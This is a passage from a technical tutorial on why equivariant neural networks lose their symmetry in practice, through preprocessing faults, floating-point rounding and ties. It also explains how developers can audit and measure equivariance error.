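A new photograph of the turned pencil reveals the problem, but turning the stored file by 90° does not. The turned file is 300 pixels wide and 400 high, so the software squeezes the pencil by the same amount as before, and the result is the original result turned by 90°. Scaling both directions by the same factor and then cropping or padding fixes the problem.

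A central square crop preserves quarter-turn symmetry only if it removes equally many pixels from opposite sides. Cutting 255 pixels down to 224 removes 15 from one side and 16 from the other, so a quarter-turn shifts the crop by a pixel relative to the picture. Turns by other angles can move details in the corners out of the crop. A detail 100 pixels above and 100 to the right of the center lies inside a 224-pixel crop, but a 45° turn can put it 141 pixels straight above the center, outside the crop. Blanking everything outside the largest circle that fits in the square prevents this. A fixed crop also breaks shift symmetry at its edges, much as padding and position encodings do inside a network.

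### Thinning point clouds

A *voxel grid* divides space into small cubes and records which of them contain points. With cubes 1 centimeter wide, points at 0.9 and 1.1 centimeters fall into different cubes. If both shift by 0.2 centimeters, to 1.1 and 1.3, they fall into the same one. Shifts by whole cubes and quarter-turns about the grid's center move the pattern of occupied cubes without changing it, but other shifts and rotations can change the pattern. The error then typically rises and falls as the object slides, repeating every centimeter. Centering the grid on the point cloud removes the dependence on shifts. For arbitrary rotations, the network has to receive the coordinates themselves.

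*Farthest-point sampling* starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those already chosen. It uses only distances, so rotating or shifting the cloud doesn't change which points it selects from a given start. But programs often start from the first point in the file, which makes the selection depend on point order. If two points are kept from 0, 4 and 10 on a line, starting from 0 gives 0 and 10, while starting from 4 gives 4 and 10. Reordering the file can therefore change the output even when the network itself is exactly invariant to order. Starting from the point farthest from the cloud's center avoids this unless two points tie. A random start makes the output vary between runs on the same file.

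Some loaders depend on file order more directly. If a scanner writes points from top to bottom and the loader keeps the first 1,024, the network may receive only the top of the object. Rotating the stored coordinates keeps the same 1,024 points, so a test that does this will pass. Shuffling the file or rescanning the object on its side selects different points. The loader should keep all the points or choose among them by distance.

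### Neighbor lists and energy conservation

Many networks for molecules and point clouds pass information only between neighboring points, so software first lists each point's neighbors. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (Borgi, Severino and colleagues, 2026) proves that its network is equivariant if these connections are fixed or depend only on invariant quantities. Distances are invariant, so connecting each atom to every other atom within 6 ångströms meets this condition.

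Limiting each atom to its four nearest neighbors preserves the symmetry only when there is no tie at the cutoff. In a simple cubic crystal, each atom has six nearest neighbors at the same distance. A cap of four drops two of them based on file order or tiny rounding errors, so the remaining four may all lie in one plane. Reordering the file or rotating the crystal can then change which plane that is. Keeping every tied neighbor fixes this.

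A cap on the number of neighbors can also make the prediction jump when an atom moves slightly, a fault that rotation tests miss. For example, a neighbor that moves from 3.01 to 2.99 ångströms can push another, at 3.00, off the list. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, studied such faults in eSEN, a network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and calculates forces from the slope of that energy. In a simulation of an isolated system, the total energy should stay constant. They changed one design choice at a time and ran 81 simulations of inorganic materials and seven of organic molecules, each covering 100 picoseconds. Errors in the table are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

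| Version of eSEN | Energy error, inorganic | Energy error, organic | In simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.02 | 0.23 | Conserves energy |
| Capped neighbor list | 17.30 | 0.24 | Does not conserve energy |
| Abrupt cutoff | 17.60 | 0.23 | Does not conserve energy |
| Activations on the coarsest grid | 17.05 | 0.26 | Less accurate than on finer grids |
| Activations on the finest grid | 17.12 | 0.33 | Better than on the coarsest grid |

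The standard version keeps every neighbor within 6 ångströms and multiplies each one's contribution by a factor that falls smoothly to zero at that distance. Without this factor, an atom crossing the cutoff gains or loses its influence abruptly.

The grid versions break rotation symmetry as well, because applying an activation on a grid of directions causes aliasing. eSEN's gated activations instead multiply each feature by a factor calculated from invariant quantities, so they need no grid.

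Ordinary test errors don't reliably reveal these faults. The cap raised the inorganic error by less than 2%. The organic error was higher on the finest grid than on the coarsest, even though finer grids conserve energy better.

### Steps after the network

Robot controllers often predict scaled movements, which software converts back into physical units. *FAN* (2026) describes a conversion that uses separate percentiles for each action dimension, and *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training such controllers, also computes its statistics per dimension. Suppose the conversion multiplies the first coordinate by 10 centimeters and the second by 4. When the scene makes a quarter-turn, an equivariant network correctly changes its output from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the arm moves 4 centimeters instead of 10. Using the same factor for both coordinates fixes this too.

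Limiting each component separately causes a similar fault. If software clips every force component to the range −100 to 100, a force of 120 along an axis drops to 100, but the same force at 45° has components of 84.9 and passes unchanged. Clipping can also change a force's direction. For example, (200, 50) becomes (100, 50), which turns it from 14° to 27°. Limiting the force vector's length while keeping its direction avoids both problems.

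Borgi and colleagues report that the simulator that produces their training data for charged particles clips any component that exceeds a limit. Whenever this happens, the correct answers lose rotation symmetry, so no equivariant network can match them all.

A planner that limits each component of a movement to 1 allows a step of length 1 along an axis but 1.41 along a diagonal. A target 10 units away takes ten steps along an axis but eight along a diagonal, so the plan does not rotate with the scene. Only quarter-turns and reflections leave this box-shaped limit unchanged, which is why Wang requires the planner to share the model's symmetry. A limit on the step's length is the same at every angle. If the motors impose the box-shaped limit, however, the task has only the box's symmetry, and the developer should claim only that symmetry.

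### A stage-by-stage audit

Small differences between scores that should be equal are a warning sign. One of Borgi and colleagues' classifiers scored 84.68% on shapes turned about the vertical and 85.74% on shapes turned in any direction. An exactly invariant classifier would score the same on both if the weights and the points before rotation were the same. The difference could come from freshly sampled points, tied neighbors or separate training runs, and identifying the cause requires checking each stage.

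1. Fix everything that can vary between runs, including the training-set statistics, the random seeds and any random cropping.
2. Choose a transformation with no special relation to the axes, such as a 37° rotation about a tilted axis. Add a shift and a reordering if the guarantee covers them.
3. Write down how the transformation should act on the data after each stage.
4. Run the original and the transformed raw input, saving the data after every stage. Transform the saved original data and compare them with the data from the transformed input. The first difference larger than rounding error locates a fault.
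5. Replace the faulty data with the correct data and continue, because one fault can hide another further on.
6. Carry on to the final command or decision, including any clipping and conversion of units.
7. Repeat the audit with a new recording of the turned object, which can expose faults in framing and scan order. Then move one point slightly in the original input and look for jumps.

The table applies step 4 to the points (4, 1) and (2, 1) and the per-axis spreads of 2 and 1. It uses a quarter-turn to keep the numbers simple.

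| After this stage | Original input | Turned input | Correct result for the turned input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | (4, 1), (2, 1) | (−1, 4), (−1, 2) | (−1, 4), (−1, 2) |
| Subtracting the cloud's own center | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) |
| Dividing by the spreads | (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) |
| Network that measures the distance between the points | 1 | 2 | 1 |

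The final answer is wrong, but the network is not at fault. The first mismatch appears when the software divides by the spreads.

Li and colleagues used substitution, as in step 5, to find out why their complete robot controller still failed about one attempt in ten. Before the image reaches the network, a preprocessing step estimates how far the scene has turned and warps the image to undo the turn. Supplying the true angle raised success only from 90.4% to 90.9%. Replacing the warped image with a true image from the standard view raised it to 97.3% overall, and from 82.1% to 96.8% at angles of 25° or more. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from the warp, which treats the scene as flat on the table and so misplaces anything with height.

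## Rounding error and ties in computer arithmetic

Even after a developer fixes every faulty stage of a pipeline, f(gx) and f(x) can differ in their last digits because computers round almost every result. The difference is usually harmless, but it can become large in a long simulation or a choice between nearly equal candidates.

### Why the order of addition matters

A *floating-point* number consists of a sign, a fixed number of digits and a power of two, so the gap between neighboring numbers grows with their size. The standard 32-bit format stores 23 binary digits after the point, so neighboring numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart just above 1 and 8 apart near 100 million.

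To add two numbers, the computer rounds their exact sum to the nearest number in the format. Since a + b and b + a have the same exact sum, they round to the same result, so addition commutes. Adding three numbers takes two roundings, and the grouping decides what the computer rounds first. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1.

In the first calculation, 100,000,001 lies between the neighbors 100,000,000 and 100,000,008 and rounds down. Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*.

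Rounding error affects any network that adds up the members of a set. If the program adds from left to right, four of the six orderings of 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸ give 0 and the other two give 1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a milder example. Adding 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁵, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of the exact answer of zero. Taking a maximum involves no rounding, so PointNet's maximum is the same in every order.

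Some transformations cause no rounding. A quarter-turn in the plane only swaps the coordinates and changes a sign, so x₁² + x₂² is identical in every digit, provided the processor rounds both squares before adding them. With three coordinates, a quarter-turn can change the order of addition, which can change the last digit of the sum. Under a 37° rotation, the computer has to round the coordinates themselves.

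### Number formats and the errors they cause

Graphics processors offer faster formats with fewer digits. TF32 rounds the inputs of a matrix product to 10 binary digits after the point, although the program still stores them as 32-bit numbers. Bfloat16 keeps 7 binary digits after the point.

Recent measurements come from interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. *ILMlip* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) rotated a random cell of 40 atoms and compared the predicted forces in 64-bit arithmetic. *Accelerating SO(2)-Equivariant Materials Models through Low-Precision Emulation* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) tested lower-precision formats on the forces from UMA, another potential, and on MALOQ, which predicts a matrix describing a material's electrons. It allowed an equivariance error of 10⁻⁴.

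| Format | Digits after the point | Largest relative rounding error | Measured equivariance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 52 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | At most 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ electronvolts per ångström (ILMlip forces) |
| 32-bit | 23 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Within the 10⁻⁴ tolerance (UMA and MALOQ) |
| TF32 | 10 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | Just outside the tolerance |
| Bfloat16 | 7 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | About 100 times further out |

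A network performs many operations, so its error can exceed that of a single rounding. *How simple can you go?* (Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues, 2026) found that the equivariance error of SpookyNet, an equivariant network, in 32-bit arithmetic was larger for larger molecules. Rounding is the only possible source of that error.

Software can lower the precision without warning. *E3J* (2026) compares programs for equivariant operations and reports errors between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ for most of them in 32-bit arithmetic. The exception was e3nn, whose error was about 4 × 10⁻⁴ unless the user set the precision of matrix products to its highest value.

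Researchers disagree about whether TF32 is accurate enough. In a small ILMlip model, it changed the forces by 0.90 meV/Å on average and 15.5 meV/Å at most, compared with 0.0026 and 0.045 meV/Å for full 32-bit arithmetic. A smaller and a larger model in the same family have average force errors of 123 and 101 meV/Å, so the average change from TF32 is under 1% of the model's existing error. Hänseroth and Dreßler use TF32 in production.

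*SO3LR Tauri* (2026) rejects TF32 for another potential. TF32 shifted that potential's energy by up to 1.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, compared with 0.0001 in full 32-bit arithmetic, and the energy also depended on whether the program evaluated the atoms all at once or region by region. In MALOQ, TF32 raised the average prediction error by 21.6%. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) reports significant noise in forces with reduced precision such as TF32 but no improvement from 32 to 64 bits, so going beyond 32 bits seems to bring little extra accuracy.

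### Transformers that can detect the order of their inputs

Without position encodings, a transformer is equivariant to reordering its tokens in exact arithmetic. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) prove in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* that rounding can destroy nearly all of this symmetry when the computer adds from left to right. Every such network remains equivariant to swapping the first two tokens, because x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₁ round to the same number and all later additions are unchanged. For every other change in token order, some choice of network and weights breaks the symmetry.

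The proof uses sums that depend on which of three tokens comes last. One such sum adds 1 + u, 1 + 2u and 1 + 2u, where u is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the computer can represent. The exact total is 3 + 5u, but representable numbers between 2 and 4 are 2u apart. When a result falls halfway between two neighbors, the computer picks the one whose last binary digit is zero.

- If 1 + u comes first, the first addition gives 2 + 3u, which rounds to 2 + 4u. Adding 1 + 2u gives 3 + 6u.
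- If 1 + u comes last, the first addition gives exactly 2 + 4u. Adding 1 + u gives 3 + 5u, which rounds to 3 + 4u.

An attention layer can use this difference to identify the last of any three distinct tokens. Doing this for every group of three recovers the whole order, except for which of the first two tokens came first. Later layers can then use that information to compute any output that respects the symmetry of swapping those two tokens.

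Park and colleagues construct these weights by hand, and their proof gives no reason to expect training to produce them. But the theorem still limits what "exact up to rounding" can guarantee across all weight settings, because later layers can amplify the tiny initial discrepancy until it is as large as the format allows.

Which reorderings are certain to leave the computed sum unchanged also depends on how the program groups the additions. If it computes (a + b) + (c + d), as programs that split sums among processors often do, eight of the 24 orderings are certain to give the same result.

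Rounding can also lose information. In bfloat16, a sum built by repeatedly adding 1 stops growing at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. For a format with p digits after the point, Park and colleagues prove that there are order-respecting functions that no floating-point transformer can compute once a sequence has 9 × 2ᵖ tokens. That length is 1,152 tokens in bfloat16 and about 75 million in the 32-bit format.

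### When a tiny error matters

By the margin bound given earlier, rounding errors of up to 10⁻⁶ in a classifier's scores can change the predicted class only when the margin is 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less.

Rounding error can do more damage when the network sorts values or picks the largest. Suppose canonicalization rotates a point cloud to put the point farthest from the origin on the positive horizontal axis, and the farthest points are (5, 0) and (3, 4), both at distance 5. The program picks (5, 0) because it comes first. After a 37° rotation, rounding may make the other point appear farther by one part in ten million. The program then picks that point, which changes the standard pose by 53°. Tied norms in polyphase sampling cause the same kind of failure.

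Long simulations can amplify rounding errors, like any other small mismatch. In a system that doubles differences at every step, a rounding error reaches 1 at step 24 in 32-bit arithmetic, and switching to 64-bit arithmetic only delays this to step 53.

*FACTO* (2026) tested energy conservation in simulations of 64 silicon atoms lasting 500,000 steps. In the first run in each format, TF32 conserved energy less well than 32-bit arithmetic, by a factor of about 7 on one measure and 24 on another. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, test reversibility by running a simulation forward, reversing all the velocities, running it for the same number of steps and measuring how far the atoms end up from their starting positions. In exact arithmetic, a deterministic force that depends only on position would return them exactly. Higher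 precision can also help networks without built-in symmetry, such as Eissler and colleagues' MD-ET, where it made long simulations more stable.

Calculating vibrations amplifies force errors in a single step, because the program moves an atom slightly and divides the change in force by the distance moved. Dividing by 0.01 ångströms multiplies any noise in the force by 100. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* reports that moving the atoms farther partly reduced the effect of low precision.

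Rounding error hardly affects some other calculations. *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data* (2026) compared 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic by relaxing compressed and stretched diamond crystals into a low-energy arrangement. The final energies differed by at most about one millionth of an electronvolt per atom.

### The same input in a different batch

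Servers process several inputs together in a *batch*, and an input's result can depend on the batch's size. In language models, the usual cause is that software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. People often blame processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines show that this is not usually the cause. They repeated one matrix product 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results. A user can't control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the server.

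A large Qwen model gave 80 different responses when asked the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, even though it always chose its most probable next token. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A tiny change in the scores was enough to flip a near-tie between tokens, and the responses then continued from different text.

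A difference in batch size can also look like a broken symmetry. If a developer runs an original image alone and its rotated copies as a batch, the outputs may differ because of the batch size rather than the rotation. Using the same batch size for both avoids this.

### Small constants that break scale symmetry

Some errors that look like rounding come from the formula. Many networks normalize a vector x by dividing it by its root mean square r, and programmers add a small constant ε to prevent division by zero:

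C(x) = x / √(r² + ε).

A rotation leaves r unchanged, so this step remains exactly rotation-equivariant. Multiplying x by a positive number c should leave the normalized vector unchanged, but r² grows by a factor of c² while ε stays fixed. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, prove that the root mean square of C(cx) − C(x) is at most

(ε / 2r²) · |1/c² − 1|.

Suppose ε = 10⁻⁵ and the input shrinks to a tenth of its size. For r = 1, the bound is 0.0005, which is close to the actual change. For r = 0.01, ε is no longer small compared with r², and the size of the normalized vector falls from 0.95 to 0.30. Changing units can have the same effect. Giving a molecule's coordinates in meters instead of ångströms divides them by ten billion, and the normalized vector almost vanishes.

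Higher precision does not help, because the mismatch exists in exact arithmetic too. Kim and colleagues point out that the error disappears if ε grows by c² along with r². For example, a program could set ε to a small fixed fraction of the mean square over the whole input, with a separate rule for an all-zero input. A developer can distinguish a misplaced constant from rounding by doubling the input. Doubling changes only the power of two in each number, so it causes no rounding unless a number leaves the format's range.

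### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is higher precision, but it slows computation. Replacing TF32 with full 32-bit arithmetic slowed the smallest ILMlip model to 83% of its original simulation speed and the largest to 29%. In another test, 64-bit arithmetic slowed two of the models to 53% and 35%. *FACTO* recovers most of the 32-bit accuracy on bfloat16 hardware by splitting every number into a main part and a remainder, so each matrix product requires three bfloat16 products instead of one. None of these methods resolves exact ties.

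**A fixed summation order** makes results repeatable. When Thinking Machines kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. With the fixed order, processing 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, and the matrix products alone were about 20% slower than the standard ones. Fixing the order does not make a network invariant to reordering, because the program still adds the members in the order they appear in the file.

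Sorting the numbers before adding them removes the dependence on order, which protects the symmetry but doesn't make the sum accurate. For example, 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸ always give 0 when sorted first, although the true sum is 1. Sorting also adds time to every sum. For a model averaged over the four quarter-turns of an image, sorting only the four outputs can be enough. Rotating the image only reorders the four copies, and most matrix routines compute the same result for a copy wherever it is in the batch.

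**Integer accumulation** can protect both. The program converts the numbers to integers with a common scale and then adds them. The addition involves no rounding as long as the total fits in the integer type. With a scale of 1, the example gives 1 in every order. The scale must not depend on the order either, so the program can base it on the largest absolute value.

Lu and colleagues use integers to speed up matrix products. They split each 32-bit number into 8-bit slices, multiply the slices and add the products exactly as 32-bit integers. Two slices require three products and keep the equivariance error below 10⁻⁴. A medium-sized UMA model ran 3.3 times as fast as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and used 51% less peak memory. Three slices require six products and match 32-bit accuracy. The method still combines blocks of 128 entries in floating-point arithmetic, so the result can still depend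 on the order in which they are combined.

**Symmetric tie-breaking** is for choices that more precision cannot settle. Picking the candidate with the lowest index is repeatable but depends on file order, and picking the leftmost point depends on orientation. The rule should use quantities that the group leaves unchanged, such as an atom's element or the distance to its nearest neighbor. Since rounding can separate tied candidates, the program also has to treat nearly equal values as equal. But a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ creates a new jump where the difference between two values crosses 10⁻⁴.

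If the candidates still tie, the program can average the network's outputs over the tied poses, which takes one run per pose. Dym and colleagues' smoothly changing weights also avoid the new jump, because a rounding error in a distance changes the weights only slightly.

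## Measuring whether the symmetry holds

f(gx) and f(x) can differ slightly even in a correctly built invariant model, so a developer has to measure the difference and check whether rounding explains it.

### A formula for the error

The *equivariance error* is the difference between transforming before the model and transforming after it. The *relative* error divides this difference by the size of the output:

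relative error = average of ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

The average is over test inputs x and transformations g, and ‖ ‖ is the norm. For an invariant model, g f(x) is f(x).

Without the division, multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 would multiply the error by 100 without making the symmetry any worse. *REViT-v2* (Zaheer, Moon and Park, 2026) reports undivided differences for a rotation-equivariant vision transformer. Just before the classifier, the difference was 0.0022 for the four-rotation version and 0.0001 for the eight-rotation version, although only the eight-rotation version needs interpolation. The features of the two versions may differ in size, so we can't tell from these numbers which version is closer to equivariant.

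Formulas also vary between papers:

- Patel (2026), in *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics*, divides by the size of f(gx) plus the size of g f(x). The result never exceeds 1, and it is about half the relative error above.
- For a linear layer, *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) divides by the size of the weights times the size of the input, so rescaling either one has no effect.
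- Edixhoven and colleagues divide the norm of the difference by the number of entries. If every entry is off by the same amount, a feature map with four times as many entries gets half the error.

Relative error can mislead when the output is close to zero or contains a large constant. A model that always predicts zero has a relative error of 0/0, which is undefined. A large constant makes errors look small. If a molecule's energy is about 10,000 but differs by only 10 between arrangements of its atoms, an error of 1 is 0.01% of the energy but 10% of the variation the model has to predict. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the part of the energy that depends only on which atoms are present before analyzing the energy's symmetry.

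### The order of measurement

1. Test the test. Replace the model with one that returns its input, then transform, undo the transformation and compare. Any difference comes from the test itself. Then break a layer on purpose and check that the error rises.
2. Measure with random weights, before training. An exact design passes at any weights, so a failure here points to the design or the code. Randomize the weights that normally start at zero too. Patel's network starts with a last layer of zeros, so it outputs zero for every input and would pass whatever its other layers did. Biases that differ between orientations also go unnoticed while they are all zero.
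3. Avoid special angles, as in the pipeline audit. A half-turn never changes the quadratic model a·x₁² + b·x₂² + c·x₁x₂ from the first section, whatever its weights, although a quarter-turn usually does. Half-turns also hide the sign error in group convolutions described earlier.
4. Measure again after training, which can break a symmetry that only the starting weights had. Wang trained a small linear layer whose weights started out equivariant but were free to change. They ended 0.015 away from the nearest equivariant weights with Adam, a common training method, and 0.005 away with plain gradient descent. A layer with the symmetry built in stayed at zero.
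5. If the error is too large, test each layer separately on exactly transformed features, just as the audit tests each stage of the pipeline.

### The Lie derivative

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measures how fast the output changes at the start of a continuous transformation.

1. Pick a transformation with an adjustable strength t, such as rotation by an angle t, where t = 0 changes nothing.
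2. Transform the input by t, run the model and undo the transformation on the output. For an equivariant model, the result is the same at every t.
3. Differentiate the result with respect to t at t = 0. This is the *Lie derivative*. The software that calculates gradients for training can also calculate it, so nobody has to choose a small step.
4. Square it and average over the outputs and the test images. Gruver and colleagues call this average the *local equivariance error*.

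For the quadratic model, the Lie derivative under rotation is

2(b − a)x₁x₂ + c(x₁² − x₂²).

The derivative is zero at every point only if a = b and c = 0, the conditions for invariance found earlier. But training on the horizontal axis can produce the model x₁², whose derivative is −2x₁x₂. This is zero at every training point but −2 at (1, 1), so a test on the training data alone would not reveal the fault. Gruver and colleagues prove that if the derivative is zero at every input, the model is equivariant to all transformations that can be built up gradually from no change, which don't include mirror reflections.

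The network's Lie derivative also shows which layers cause the error. By the chain rule, it is a sum with one term per layer, and each term is that layer's own error after the later layers have enlarged or shrunk it. Adding up the sizes of the terms can overstate the network's error because terms can cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2 give a total of 1.

In trained convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and activation functions. In vision transformers, cutting the image into patches contributed most, and the rest was spread over normalization, attention and the other nonlinear layers. Gruver and colleagues conclude that aliasing is the main cause, but they don't give a single percentage for its share. Their evidence is partly indirect. In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and rescaling as for shifts, which suggests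 a common cause. They also prove that aliasing alone causes error under shifts, and that a wave's contribution to this error grows with the square of the difference between its true and recorded frequencies.

Tests that shift images by whole pixels completely miss the aliasing in activation functions. Fractional shifts reveal it, but comparing layers of different sizes then requires choosing a scale. Gruver and colleagues found that this choice can change which layers seem responsible.

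They also surveyed 410 pretrained image classifiers. The more accurate ones had lower equivariance errors, and at equal accuracy, convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly. Within a model family, larger models had lower errors. Increasing model size, using more data and improving training generally reduced the error more than adding Zhang's blur to ResNet-50 did. Because the surveyed models differ in many ways at once, the correlation does not show that lower equivariance error improves accuracy.

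The errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images unlike anything in the training set. A developer should therefore measure these errors on the kind of data the model will receive. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts the method to check whether a network behaves the same way at different sampling rates.

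### Averaging over the whole group

The Lie derivative describes what happens close to one orientation. Domina and colleagues instead use every orientation of an input. They apply each rotation g, run the model and turn the output back, which gives g⁻¹f(gx). An equivariant model gives the same result each time, so their error A is the standard deviation of the results:

A² = average of ‖f(gx)‖² − ‖average of g⁻¹f(gx)‖².

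At distance 2 from the origin and angle θ, the model x₁² returns 4 cos²θ, which equals 2 + 2 cos 2θ. The average output is 2 and the average squared output is 6, so A² = 6 − 4 = 2 and A is about 1.41. The starting orientation doesn't affect A, because the averages cover the whole orbit.

Domina and colleagues also split the average square into parts according to how they vary with rotation. In the example, the constant contributes 4 and the wave contributes 2. In three dimensions, one part stays constant, one varies like the components of an arrow, and others vary in more complicated ways. An energy should have only the constant part, and a force only the arrow part. Unlike A, this split works on hidden layers with no prescribed rule for how their values should transform.

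Having only the right part is necessary for equivariance but not sufficient. A model that doubles the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the others alone has only the arrow part, yet it isn't equivariant, because it stretches space along a fixed axis. A developer therefore needs A to check the output. The split can then show what kind of unwanted variation the output contains, and the Lie derivative shows which layer introduced the error.

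*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) gives a related calculation of how much of a model's prediction error comes from broken symmetry. If the task has the symmetry and all orientations are equally likely, the mean squared error is exactly the squared error of the prediction averaged over orientations, plus the spread around that average. In the example, the correct answer is 4 and the averaged prediction is 2, so the squared error of the average is 4. The spread is A² = 2. Broken symmetry therefore accounts for a third of the total error of 6, and making the model perfectly invariant by averaging would leave the other two thirds.

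On three molecular tasks, five to ten random rotations per input were enough for a stable estimate. Small samples understate the spread, so Shen and colleagues multiply it by N/(N − 1) for N rotations, or 1.25 for five.

### Consistency, accuracy and the worst case

A classifier that calls every image a cat is perfectly consistent but usually wrong, so consistency and accuracy need separate measurements.

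Patel's experiment shows how far equivariance error and the increase in forecast error under rotation can diverge. The networks predicted how the velocities at scattered points in a fluid change over one short time step. Most of the training flows had similar orientations. The equivariance errors use Patel's formula. The last column gives the largest increase in forecast error among 1,000 random rotations.

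| Model | Equivariance error | Forecast error, original | Forecast error, rotated | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the current velocities | Undefined | 0.01222 | 0.01222 | None |
| Ordinary graph network | 0.238 | 0.01142 | 0.01158 | 2.45% |
| The same, trained on rotated flows | 0.136 | 0.01151 | 0.01153 | 0.72% |
| Patel's equivariant network | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.01149 | 0.01149 | 0.00004% |

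Copying the current velocities is exactly equivariant but predicts no change in them, and Patel's network improves on it by only 6%. The ordinary network is slightly more accurate in the original orientation despite its large equivariance error. That error is in the predicted change in velocity, and velocities change by only about 1.2% per step, so even a large relative error in the change barely affects the forecast.

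Average error can understate the error at particular orientations. Rotation raised the ordinary network's forecast error by about 1.5% on average, but by 2.45% at the worst of the sampled rotations. Patel notes that even this maximum is not a guaranteed limit. If a fault affected 0.3% of all rotations, a test of 1,000 random rotations would miss it about 5% of the time. For a small group such as the quarter-turns, a test can try every transformation, but it cannot try every input. Only a proof covers all inputs, but it applies to the formula rather than the code, so the developer still needs the test to find coding mistakes.

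### What the size of the error reveals

The size of a relative error suggests its cause, and one further measurement usually confirms it.

| Relative error | Usual cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁴ | Rounding in 64-bit arithmetic | None needed |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic | Switch to 64-bit; the error should almost vanish |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | A reduced-precision format such as TF32 | Force full 32-bit arithmetic |
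| 10⁻³ to 1 | Interpolation or aliasing | Use a finer grid; the error should shrink steadily |
| Any size, whatever the precision or grid | A bug or a layer without the symmetry | Test layer by layer |

*Efficient Generalized Spherical CNNs* (2020) measured the error that aliasing causes when a ReLU is applied to signals on the rotation group. The relative error was 0.37, and it fell to 0.098, 0.032 and 0.0096 with samples 2, 4 and 8 times as dense. Denser sampling would not reduce the error in this way if the cause were a filter that turns the wrong way.

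Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller. If the measured error barely changes, rounding in the main calculation is not the cause. Wang lists errors of about 10⁻⁶ for a three-dimensional network in 64-bit arithmetic and attributes errors of this size to the software library. Ordinary 64-bit rounding would produce far smaller errors, so some part of the calculation is probably less precise, perhaps because it uses constants stored in 32 bits.

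If errors are at the rounding level for nearly all inputs but much larger for a few, the likely cause of the larger errors is a tie. In Patel's network, for instance, rounding could add or remove a neighbor that lies exactly at the cutoff distance, although Patel saw no sign of this.

Whether an error can change the predicted class depends on the margin. By the bound given earlier, a change of at most 10⁻⁶ in each score cannot change the class when the margin is 0.1, but a change of 0.08 can, because scores of 2.0 and 1.9 could become 1.92 and 1.98. The error compared with the margin has to be the largest change in any score, in the same units as the margin, so an average or relative error must first be converted. For example, if an image's scores have a norm of 5, a relative error of 10⁻⁶ means that no score changes by more than 5 × 10⁻⁶.

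Domina and colleagues saw such changes in a network that classifies points along particle tracks. Rotating the tracks changed the predicted class of some points, and the equivariance error was large at those points.

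## Results of training on few transformations and testing on many

An equivariance error at the rounding level confirms that a model has the symmetry, but it doesn't measure the model's accuracy or show whether an ordinary model would have done as well. A developer can find out by training that model and an ordinary one on a narrow set of transformations, training a second ordinary model on the whole group, and testing all three on the whole group.

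### Designing the test

Each model needs three scores:

1. **Narrow training, narrow test.** The difference between the models is what the symmetry costs or gains on familiar inputs.
2. **Narrow training, test on the whole group.** An exactly invariant model should repeat its narrow-test score, and an ordinary model usually falls.
3. **Training and test on the whole group.** This is what an ordinary model can achieve with data augmentation.

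If an ordinary model fails on unseen rotations but does well after training on them, it failed because its training data lacked those rotations, not because it was unable to learn them. A paper that leaves out an ordinary model trained on the whole group of rotations can make built-in symmetry look more necessary than it is.

Interpolation can distort the comparison because rotating an image by 30° also blurs it, and the blur may cause a network to fail. One control is to rotate the upright test images by 30° and back, which blurs them but leaves them upright. If accuracy falls on these images too, blur explains part of the failure. Quarter-turns and rotations of point coordinates avoid the problem. In *Spherical CNNs*, Cohen, Geiger and colleagues (2018) found a similar artifact when they measured their network's equivariance error. With ReLUs, the error did not grow with the number of layers,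 so they attributed it to the interpolation needed to rotate the outputs for comparison.

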